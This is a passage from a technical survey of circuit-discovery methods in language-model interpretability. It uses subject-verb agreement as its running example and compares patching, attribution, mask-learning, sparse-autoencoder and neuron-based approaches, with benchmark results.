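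| The guard's keys to the cabinet | are | is | is |
| The key to the cabinets | is | is | are |

If the network answers "are", "are", "is", the subject hypothesis has an accuracy of 100%, the first-noun hypothesis 67% and the nearest-noun hypothesis 0%. Without the sentence about the guard, the subject and first-noun hypotheses would both score 100%. High accuracy therefore supports a hypothesis only over alternatives that predict a different answer for at least one sentence.

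Geiger and colleagues illustrate the framework with a small network whose weights they set by hand. It takes two pairs of shapes and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both don't. The algorithm they compare it with has a variable for each pair. The outputs of the network and the algorithm agreed on every swap, including more than half a million that changed both variables at once. In a trained network, researchers don't know in advance which parts correspond to which variables. If they test the wrong correspondences, they may miss a structure that is there, a limitation discussed in Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*.

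### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., Redwood Research, 2022) introduced another test of what a circuit computes. The test keeps each variable's value the same, randomises everything else, and checks that the output stays the same, whereas an interchange intervention changes a variable and checks that the output changes as predicted.

Suppose the hypothesis is that one head brings the subject's number to the word before the verb, and that nothing else matters for the choice between singular and plural. To scrub "The keys to the cabinet", the algorithm works backwards from the output:

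1. It replaces the head's output with the head's output on a random sentence that also has a plural subject, such as "The boys near the car".
2. It replaces everything else that feeds the output with values from a random sentence of either number.
3. If the hypothesis also specifies that the head reads the number from the subject's position, the algorithm repeats the procedure one step back. The head then receives the subject's vector from yet another plural sentence, and its other inputs from random ones.

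If the model still prefers the plural verb as strongly as before, the hypothesis passes. If the preference weakens, the hypothesis omits something the model uses or is wrong about what the head carries.

The hypothesis that the head carries the first noun's number would allow different replacements. For "The guard's keys to the cabinet", the algorithm could use the head's output on "The key to the cabinet", because the first noun is singular in both. If the head carries the subject's number, the model would lean towards "is" and the score would fall. But if the subject is the first noun in every sentence of the dataset, the two hypotheses allow the same replacements and get the same score.

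Geiger and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing never changes a variable in the proposed algorithm and uses the algorithm only to choose replacement activations. They therefore group it with ablation tests of whether a circuit is sufficient. It is more demanding than ordinary ablation because it also replaces activations inside the circuit.

The method gave disappointing results on simple mechanisms. Redwood Research tested a detailed account of how a small transformer decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Hypotheses covering parts of the account preserved 84–88% of the model's performance, and the full account preserved 72%. The standard two-head explanation of induction preserved only 35% in a two-layer model, on web text where induction is likely to help. The figure rose to 86% after the researchers expanded the explanation to let the induction heads compare three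 consecutive tokens instead of one and to include several other paths. One team member has since written that the method's main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the team to abandon that line of research a few months later.

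## Searching for the connections by hand and by algorithm

All these tests need a proposed circuit, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges to choose from. Researchers first traced circuits by hand, one edge at a time. They later wrote algorithms that remove edges, estimate the importance of every edge at once, or learn which edges to keep.

### Path patching and the name circuit

Activation patching changes a head's output for everything downstream of it. Path patching changes it for only one receiver. Suppose head A copies the subject's number from "keys" to "to", and a later head B copies it from "to" to "cabinet". To test the connection between them, a researcher would take these steps:

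1. Run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", and save every head's output on both.
2. Run the plural sentence again, but give A its output from the singular sentence. Hold every other head except B at its saved plural output, so that A's change can't reach B through a third head. Record what B now produces.
3. Run the plural sentence once more with B's output replaced by the recorded one, and let everything after B respond as usual.

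If the model now favours "is", B uses what A wrote. If A affects the verb only through some other head, the model's preference stays the same. The researcher can also limit the change to B's query, key or value to find out which kind of composition links the two heads.

In 2022, Wang and colleagues used path patching to find GPT-2 small's name circuit, which supplies "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John. They worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect the queries of those heads, and so on towards the input. The circuit's 26 heads fall into seven groups.

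| Group | Heads | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy each word's identity to the next position |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition with the help of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this information to the last word and steer later heads away from "John" |
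| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy "Mary" if the name movers fail |

The name circuit became the template for later work, and researchers still test new search methods by checking whether they recover its heads. But its task is only partly syntactic. "Mary" is the indirect object and the second "John" is a subject, yet the model can find the answer by detecting which name occurs twice. In "The keys to the cabinet", no noun is repeated, and only the structure of the phrase determines which noun the verb agrees with. Wang and colleagues' method for tracing connections also works for agreement, but their account of what the heads do may not apply there.

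### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023 with ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). The algorithm starts with the whole graph and works from the output back to the input. At each part of the model, it tries replacing each incoming edge's value with the value from the partner sentence. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, the algorithm removes the edge for good. The edges that remain are the circuit.

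The order in which ACDC tests edges matters when a model has backups. Suppose two edges each carry the subject's number and either one is enough. ACDC can remove the first with no effect on the output, but the second is then essential and has to stay. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete, and testing the edges in the opposite order would have kept the first instead.

ACDC is also slow because it runs the model separately for each edge. This approach is practical for GPT-2 small but not for models with billions of parameters.

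### Edge attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed and Syed and colleagues extended to edges, estimates the effect of each patch without carrying it out. It relies on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the logit difference would change if an entry of a vector changed slightly. For an edge from part u to part v, the score is

score = (u on the corrupted sentence − u on the clean sentence) · (gradient with respect to v's input)

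with the gradient taken on the clean sentence. Suppose patching would change two entries of u's output by −2 and +0.5, and the gradients for those entries are 0.4 and −0.2. The score is −0.8 − 0.1 = −0.9, so the method predicts that patching this edge would lower the logit difference by 0.9. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, are enough to score every edge in the model.

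The estimate is exact if the output responds linearly to the change, but it can fail badly if the response levels off. Let z be the strength of the plural signal, and suppose the model's score is min(z, 1), which stays flat once z reaches 1. The clean sentence has z = 3 and the corrupted one has z = 0, so patching lowers the score from 1 to 0, a change of −1. But the gradient at z = 3 is 0, so the estimated change is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0. A search based on this estimate would discard the edge, even though the whole behaviour depends on it.

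Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov addressed the problem in 2024 with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which averages the gradient along a path between the corrupted and the clean values. In the example, the gradient is 1 from z = 0 to z = 1 and 0 from z = 1 to z = 3. The average is 1/3, so the estimate is −3 × 1/3 = −1, which is the true change.

In practice the average covers only a few points. With five points, at z = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, only the first has a gradient of 1. The average is then 0.2 and the estimate −0.6, which is too small but probably still large enough to keep the edge. Each extra point requires another pass through the model.

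### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) corrects the estimate without the extra passes. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining a network's predictions. The coefficient comes from a backward pass that treats some quantities as constants, including the attention weights, the scaling factor in layer normalisation and part of the MLP's nonlinear function.

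In the example, min(z, 1) equals z × 1/3 at z = 3. If we hold the factor of 1/3 constant, the coefficient is 1/3 and the estimate is again −1. But this shortcut can be wrong. If the corrupted sentence has z = 2 instead of 0, patching doesn't change the score, but the same coefficient predicts a small drop.

| Clean z | Corrupted z | True change | Plain gradient | Averaged gradient | Constant factor, as in RelP |
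|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both kinds of estimate with exact activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Mary and John, in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. RelP improved on attribution patching most for the MLPs and the residual stream, and less for attention outputs. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

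RelP treats the attention weights as constants, which may be a drawback for agreement. If an early head marks "keys" as the subject and this makes a later head attend to that word, RelP does not attribute that effect to the early head. Still, on three agreement templates in Pythia-70M, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those found by averaging gradients over 10 steps, with much less computation. Arora and colleagues later used RelP to build circuits out of neurons.

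All the methods so far need minimal pairs, and a different choice of pairs can lead to a different circuit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, ranked heads using only paraphrases. For each task, they took 100 sentences with five paraphrases each and computed the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights. Within each layer, they looked for the few directions that best account for these gradients across the sentences, and gave high scores to the heads whose weights contribute most to those directions. In GPT-2 small, the rankings were about as good as those of EAP and EAP-IG, including on agreement sentences from BLiMP. On the name task, the top ten heads were all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. Zhang and colleagues still needed sentence pairs to test the rankings.

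### Learning a mask

Gradient descent can also choose the edges together instead of scoring each one separately. In mask learning, every edge has a number α between 0 and 1, and the receiving part gets the mixture

α × (normal value) + (1 − α) × (value from the partner sentence)

Training adjusts only the α values, not the model's weights. It penalises a mask for moving the output away from the whole model's and for keeping many edges. After training, researchers round the values to get a list of edges. If two edges are redundant, the penalty on edges favours dropping one, so the circuit can be incomplete for the same reason as with ACDC.

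The strength of the penalty determines the size of the circuit, so researchers usually have to train a new mask for each size they want. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Matryoshka attribution* with a method called MAttr. At every training step, MAttr draws a size k at random, keeps roughly the k parts with the highest scores, and adjusts the scores to improve the result. One training run therefore produces a ranking from which researchers can take circuits of any size. Training ordinary masks for every size took about 50 times as much computation.

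In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) instead trained a mask over the weights within a single attention or MLP block to make the block's outputs cluster by a property they had chosen. If the property is the subject's number, the outputs should point in one direction for singular subjects and another for plural ones. They then checked whether the outputs clustered the same way on new sentences, and ablated the selected weights to test whether the model needed them.

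Circuit probing was less likely than an ordinary probe to pick up information the model doesn't use. Lepori and colleagues trained a small transformer to compute a² + b modulo 113, a task that never requires b². A linear probe recovered b² with 100% accuracy, while circuit probing reached 54.9%, close to the 50% expected by chance. However, ablating the weights that circuit probing had selected for b² ruined the model's performance, so damage from ablation doesn't by itself show that the selected weights compute the property.

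Lepori and colleagues found the clearest agreement result in the attention block of layer 6 of GPT-2 small. They searched for weights using sentences that contained one distractor and compared the logits of "is" and "are". Ablating the selected weights made the model much worse at choosing between the two words, including in new sentences with two distractors. Ablating five random sets of the same size did not reduce its performance.

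Lepori and colleagues did not find a circuit for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Medium, though they did find one for reflexive pronouns, as in "the consultants injured themselves". They caution that the method can't show that a computation is absent. The larger model may spread agreement over several blocks, which a search within single blocks could miss. But the search succeeded in only one of two closely related models, so the evidence that agreement depends on one compact block is weak.

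### A verb-conjugation circuit in GPT-2

In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, Africa (2025) searched for a circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 small that chooses between forms such as "walks" and "walk". The 6,400 prompts were short, such as "Alice" or "Alice and Bob", and varied in six ways, including tense and negation, with 100 prompts for each of the 64 combinations.

Africa first measured each head's effect by replacing its output with its output on a contrasting prompt. The report calls this path patching, but it changes a head's output for every receiver, so it doesn't identify individual connections. Africa then tested the heads in order, starting with the largest effect, and added each one that improved the circuit's accuracy. During this search, Africa replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with outputs from randomly chosen prompts. For singular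 names, a circuit of 12 of the 144 heads reached an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the whole model. For each harder setting, the search added more heads to these 12.

| Setting | Example (right / wrong form) | Heads | Circuit's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular name | Alice (walks / walk) | 12 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Pronoun | She (walks / walk) | 22 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
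| Plural | Alice and Bob (walk / walks) | 23 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Negation | Alice does not (walk / walks) | 29 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Past tense | Alice (walked / walk) | 55 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Opening adverb | Surprisingly, Alice (walks / walked) | 82 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Irregular verb | Alice (eats / eat) | 97 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| All combined | | 125 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The circuit did little better than guessing in the plural setting, which matters most for agreement. The basic setting contains only singular subjects, so a circuit that always preferred "walks" would get every prompt right. This evidence therefore doesn't show that the 12 heads are an agreement circuit. In the combined setting, the circuit did better but contained 87% of the model's heads, so the search had ruled out very few.

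The prompts are also a poor test of agreement. None has a distractor between subject and verb, and some of the choices don't depend on the subject's number, since "walked" and "does not walk" require no choice between singular and plural. Africa points out further limitations. The search left out MLPs and could miss heads that matter only in combination. Many of the heads mainly attend to the first word regardless of the grammar, so they may have nothing to do with agreement.

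### Ranking the methods

Comparing search methods requires shared tasks and scores. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for this purpose. It covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Its four tasks are the name task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, so it does not test agreement.

Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness of each. It then summarises the results in two scores:

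- **CPR** (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Higher is better.
- **CMD** (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

CPR and CMD can disagree because faithfulness can exceed 1. A circuit without the negative name movers, for example, may score "Mary" further above the other name than the whole model does. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 2 at every size would have a CPR of 2 and a CMD of 1, while a perfect copy of the model would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0.

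In the original comparison, the version of EAP-IG that averages gradients at points between the two sentences' input embeddings had the best average on both scores. The table gives CMD for the three model-task pairs on which Mueller and colleagues could run all of these methods.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
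| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching of whole parts | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, even though the gradient methods only approximate it. One possible reason is that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. Another is that it measures each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

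The name circuit clearly shows that second problem. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) found that patching the name movers as a group had an effect of only 0.14, against 0.74 for their backups, because the backups compensate. When various sets of later heads were also held at their normal values, which limits the compensation, the effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. A search that relied on the first pair of numbers would rank the backups above the heads that normally perform the task.

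*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which other researchers improved on the original results. One team averaged the scores from three gradient methods and a learned mask, and had the strongest CPR results. On the name task in GPT-2 small, it reached 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team noticed that an edge's score could be positive on one sample of sentences and negative on another. It improved how edges were chosen after scoring, partly by filtering out these unstable edges, and did especially well on CMD. Arad and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner, because the best method depended on the metric.

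In September 2026, MAttr took first place on the benchmark's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. CPR is the average faithfulness across circuit sizes, so a score of 5.6 means that the logit difference between the right and wrong answers is, on average, several times as large in MAttr's circuits as in the full models. This is because MAttr is trained to maximise that difference rather than match the full model's.

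Vaidyanathan and colleagues confirmed that most of MAttr's lead on CPR came from overshooting the model. They compared its circuits of whole parts with those from their own method, JuntaLearner, which tests sets of parts together. Across 12 combinations of model and task, CMD averaged about 0.92 for MAttr and 0.24 for JuntaLearner. MAttr's smallest circuits do recover more of the model's performance, but CMD is more relevant for explaining how a model chooses a verb, because an explanation should also account for parts that work against the right answer.

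Even CMD can give better scores to the wrong circuits when small size matters. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example from subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. With one ranking of heads, even the smallest circuits recovered the behaviour, while with another, circuits recovered nothing until they contained about 1% of the candidates and then overshot. The second ranking scored slightly better on both CPR and CMD because they give little weight to small circuits. The first scored better, by 0.76 to 0.59, on a measure that gives small circuits more weight and no credit for overshooting.

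The benchmark's ordering of methods also changed when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads instead of edges. They tested five tasks, including agreement, in three models, and measured how much of the behaviour disappeared when they patched the top-ranked heads. On a scale where 1 is a complete loss, JuntaLearner, with one configuration per model, averaged 0.65, and exact patching of single heads averaged 0.64. Edge attribution patching scored 0.56 and EAP-IG 0.51, the reverse of their order on MIB.

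## Choosing the parts: neurons or learned features

A search can return only the kinds of parts the researcher gives it. Researchers have built most circuits from whole attention heads and MLPs, which are coarse. Each MLP in Pythia-1b has 8,192 neurons, so knowing that one MLP matters for agreement isn't enough to tell which neurons respond to a plural subject or what they add to the residual stream. A head is smaller, but Elhage and colleagues saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense, and ablating such a head removes all three.

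### Why researchers turned away from neurons

Single neurons are the obvious smaller unit, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cats and cars. Because of such cases, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

The leading explanation was *superposition*, the theory that a model needs to represent more features than it has neurons, so it represents each feature as a direction involving many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active with a strength of 1, the activation vector has a component of 1 along that feature's direction and −0.5 along each of the others, so the active feature is still identifiable. Features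 interfere with each other when several are active at once, so the arrangement works best when few are active at a time.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the theory is right, researchers need to find the directions before they can trace a circuit. Their main tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that they train on the model's activations. It splits an activation vector x into parts:

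x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + ε

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction of length 1, which researchers call a feature, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature on the current token, which is zero or positive. The vector b is constant, and ε is the error, the part of x that the rest of the sum doesn't reproduce. In the version that Marks and colleagues trained, the SAE learns by minimising

‖ε‖ + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

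The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers interpret each feature only after training, from the texts that activate it most and the words whose probabilities change when they ablate it.

Suppose v₁ = (1, 0) stands for a plural noun, v₂ = (0.6, 0.8) for a position inside a prepositional phrase, and v₃ = (−0.6, 0.8) for something else. Given the vector (2.2, 0.7), the SAE might set the three strengths to 1.5, 1 and 0. If b is zero, the reconstruction is 1.5 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.1, 0.8), which leaves an error of (0.1, −0.1).

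For Pythia-70M, whose residual stream has 512 entries, Marks and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 times as many features, or 32,768 for each vector. On average, only 68 of them were active per token at the end of layer 3.

The SAEs accounted for 83–99% of the variance in the vectors, depending on the layer and the type of part. The unexplained variance can matter more than its size suggests. The reconstruction at the end of layer 2 captured 96% of the variance, but substituting it for the real vector raised the model's loss by 0.55, equivalent to a typical drop of about 42% in the probability of the correct next token.

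### Agreement circuits made of features

Marks and colleagues kept the errors in their circuits. The features and the error add up exactly to the original vector, so treating each as a node doesn't change what the model computes. They estimated each node's effect on the verb by averaging gradients over 10 steps, kept the nodes above a threshold, and scored the edges between them similarly. They did this for Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with public SAEs, using four sentence templates adapted from Finlayson and colleagues.

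| Template | Example | Right / wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are / is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like / likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have / has |

Marks and colleagues found that circuits of about 100 feature nodes recovered most of Pythia-70M's performance, while recovering half of it took about 1,500 neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, they needed about 500 feature nodes, compared with about 50,000 neurons. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the behaviour, while the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

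Feature circuits do better in this comparison partly because some of their nodes are error nodes. An error node is a whole vector, so it can carry far more information than one neuron, and nobody knows what it represents. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes for the residual stream, the circuits could no longer come close to the model's performance. Removing only those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. A later study of the same kind of circuit in Gemma 2 2B, *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, also found that ablating the residual-stream errors destroyed performance on agreement across a relative clause.

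To find out what the features do, Marks and colleagues labelled smaller circuits for agreement across a relative clause by hand. They found three main groups of features in both models:

- **Noun number detectors** respond to whether the subject is singular or plural.
- **Boundary detectors** respond to the beginning or end of a prepositional phrase or relative clause.
- **Verb form discriminators** raise the probability of singular or plural verb forms in general.

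The number information takes two routes. In one, the number detectors directly promote matching verb forms. In the other, attention moves the number to the last word of the relative clause with the help of the boundary detectors. This second route gives the model a way to handle the distractor, since the main subject's number becomes relevant again at the end of the clause.

Gemma also has features that detect the grammatical number of a noun phrase's main noun and stay active on every word until the phrase ends. In "the keys to the cabinet", such a feature would indicate a plural from "keys" through "cabinet". The number units in the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied behaved similarly.

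These labelled circuits had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Each had a faithfulness of 0.21, which means it accounts for about a fifth of the model's preference for the right verb. The rest depends on nodes that Marks and colleagues left out to keep the labelling manageable.

In Pythia-70M, the circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase shared more than 85% of their features, and many of the boundary features detected both structures. The simple circuit overlapped less with these two. It used many of the same features for noun number and verb form, but there is no phrase boundary to detect when a verb directly follows its subject. The circuit for agreement within a relative clause was like the simple one, because there too the verb comes right after its subject. This fits the difference Finlayson and colleagues found between adjacent and separated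 subjects. However, Marks and colleagues used a higher threshold for the simple and within-clause circuits, which by itself would remove some shared features.

Human raters also found the features easier to understand than neurons. On a scale from 0 to 100, they scored features from the relative-clause circuit 62.3 on average and neurons from the corresponding neuron circuit 30.2. Random features averaged 52.8 and random neurons 32.6. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might give different scores. The raters also tended to describe features by topic, such as politics, and to overlook grammatical patterns such as plural nouns.

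### Two changes that made neuron circuits small

The figures of 1,500 and 50,000 neurons depend on what counts as a neuron. Marks and colleagues counted any single entry in an attention output, an MLP output or the residual stream. Arora and colleagues counted the values inside the MLP, after the nonlinear function and before the projection back to the residual stream. On the same four agreement templates in Llama 3.1 8B, this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs.

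The likely reason is the nonlinear function, which acts on each neuron separately. It treats a feature that lies along one neuron differently from one spread over many, and training can favour the first arrangement. The entries of the MLP's output have no such special status. Suppose only one neuron differs between "The key" and "The keys", by 2, and its output weights are (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The MLP's output then changes by (1, −1, 1, 1). Capturing this change takes one node in a circuit made of neurons and four in a circuit made of output entries. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single neuron can affect all 4,096 entries of the output.

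The second change was to the scoring method. Arora and colleagues first used the same averaged gradients as Marks and colleagues, and neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE feature circuits. They then switched to RelP, which holds some of the model's nonlinear factors constant and needs one backward pass instead of 10. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the remaining gap between neurons and features of the MLP outputs closed.

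A better scoring method can shrink a circuit without any change to the model, because researchers build these circuits by taking the highest-scoring parts first. If 200 neurons perform the task but are scattered among the top 2,000 by score, the circuit needs 2,000 neurons to include them all. The large neuron circuits in earlier work were therefore partly a result of how researchers measured importance.

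The neurons also performed well when Arora and colleagues searched without minimal pairs, by comparing each activation with zero instead of with its value on a partner sentence. Experiments on Gemma 2 2B and 9B supported the same conclusions.

A neuron that appears at two token positions counts as two of the 200 nodes. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each position, so the circuit is a tiny part of the model's MLPs. Because the circuit contains only MLP neurons and all the attention heads keep running, it shows where the model recognises number and promotes verb forms but doesn't identify the transport heads.

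A short list of neurons can also have many connections. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed the weakest edges between them. They needed about 100,000 edges to reach faithfulness above 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and suggest grouping neurons and generating descriptions of them automatically.

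Arora and colleagues also favor neurons because neurons are part of the original model, so using them introduces no reconstruction error and requires no extra training. SAE features have other problems, such as splitting, in which one feature divides into several narrower ones. For example, a feature for plural nouns might split into one for plural animals and another for plural tools. Arora and colleagues argue that any new kind of learned feature should be compared with MLP neurons to see whether it adds anything.

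### The wider debate about neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and was one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*. He now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both contain, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

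Earlier studies found few interpretable neurons in language models. As Cammarata recounts, the median neuron in Anthropic's 2023 study scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and in an OpenAI project from the same year, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. By contrast, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, have one main function. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

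He attributes most of the apparent mixing to neurons that gradually extend from one pattern to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of triggers might think they were unrelated.

The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. Cammarata himself advises against treating it as precise. The essay also met with scepticism. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

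Goodfire followed the essay with more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to only a few of the many small MLPs in a layer. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen MLPs to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function or a clearly dominant one, although some were polysemantic. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

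A model that needs only a small share of its neurons may still need many of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group writing as inneratom-ai counted how many neurons each of 23 models had to keep if its loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A model needs these neurons to predict text in general, so its circuit for agreement could still be much smaller. But the result suggests that understanding a whole model neuron by neuron gets harder as models grow.

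The group also found that Goodfire's figure omitted the one MLP in each layer that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. With that MLP included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of about 8%.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons output. A neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so it can fire on different inputs and have the same effect. For example, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B raises the probability of "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

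Studying only the texts that activate a neuron could make an agreement circuit seem less interpretable than it is. A neuron that fires after "keys", "they" and "Alice and Bob" may seem to respond to unrelated inputs if researchers group them by meaning. But if it raises the probability of plural verbs in each case, it has a single grammatical function.

### Making the model itself sparse

Researchers can also train a model to have simpler connections instead of searching for a better description of an existing model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) keeps most of the weights at zero from the start of training, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

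In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) also simplified attention in a model that was already trained. They added a gate to every possible link between two tokens in an attention head. Each gate is either open or closed, and its probability of opening depends on the same query and key that determine the attention weight. They then continued training with a penalty on the expected number of open gates, while requiring the loss to stay near the original model's.

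| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Attention links still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

In GPT-2, this is far less than one active link per token in an average head. Circuits that explained 90% of the model's preference for the correct answer used up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges than circuits in the original models did. On a task of copying a string of letters, the remaining heads showed the expected induction pattern.

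This kind of training could make transport heads for agreement much easier to find, because a head with very few active links can copy grammatical number from only a few places. But the extra training changes the weights, so a circuit in the sparse version of GPT-2 may not exist in the original, even if the two models predict text about equally well. Researchers would have to test the circuit in the original model before using it to explain how that model handles agreement.

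### What learned features still offer

MLP neurons can't describe the attention heads in an agreement circuit, because a head has no such neurons and the individual entries of its output have no special meaning. An SAE trained on that output can separate a signal for grammatical number from whatever else the head copies. Learned features may therefore be most useful for the transport step, which the neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues leave to intact attention heads.

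Better search methods can also make feature circuits smaller. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* replaced thresholds on gradient scores with a learned mask over SAE features. On several tasks, including subject-verb agreement, the mask produced smaller circuits that recovered more of the logit difference. A fair comparison between neurons and features would need the best available search method for both.

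Editing experiments provide some of the evidence for features. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. The classifier mostly learned gender, and its lowest accuracy on any group, such as male nurses, was 24.4%. The researchers examined the 67 features in its circuit and ablated 55 that seemed irrelevant to the profession. The lowest group accuracy rose to 76.0%, and to 89.0% after retraining. Ablating 55 neurons raised it only to 41.5%, even though the researchers chose them using balanced data. But these were again neurons in the looser sense, so the experiment doesn't show that features would outperform the MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues used.

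*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that steering a model's behaviour with neurons works about as well as steering it with trained methods, but that neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Researchers can also use features to find grammatical mechanisms they did not set out to find. Marks and colleagues grouped passages of ordinary text by the model's internal activity, then searched for a circuit for each group. In one group, the next word was "to" before a verb. The circuit for this group had two largely separate mechanisms for what looked like a single behaviour. One responds to words that can come directly before "to", as in "They were excited to". The other responds to an object that comes in between, as in "They asked us to".

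Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, used SAE features to study garden-path sentences, which lead the reader towards one structure before a later word requires another. For example, "The guard knew the keys" could end there, with "keys" as the object of "knew", or continue with "were missing", which makes "keys" the subject of a new verb. They looked for the features that determine which continuation, and therefore which reading, a model prefers.

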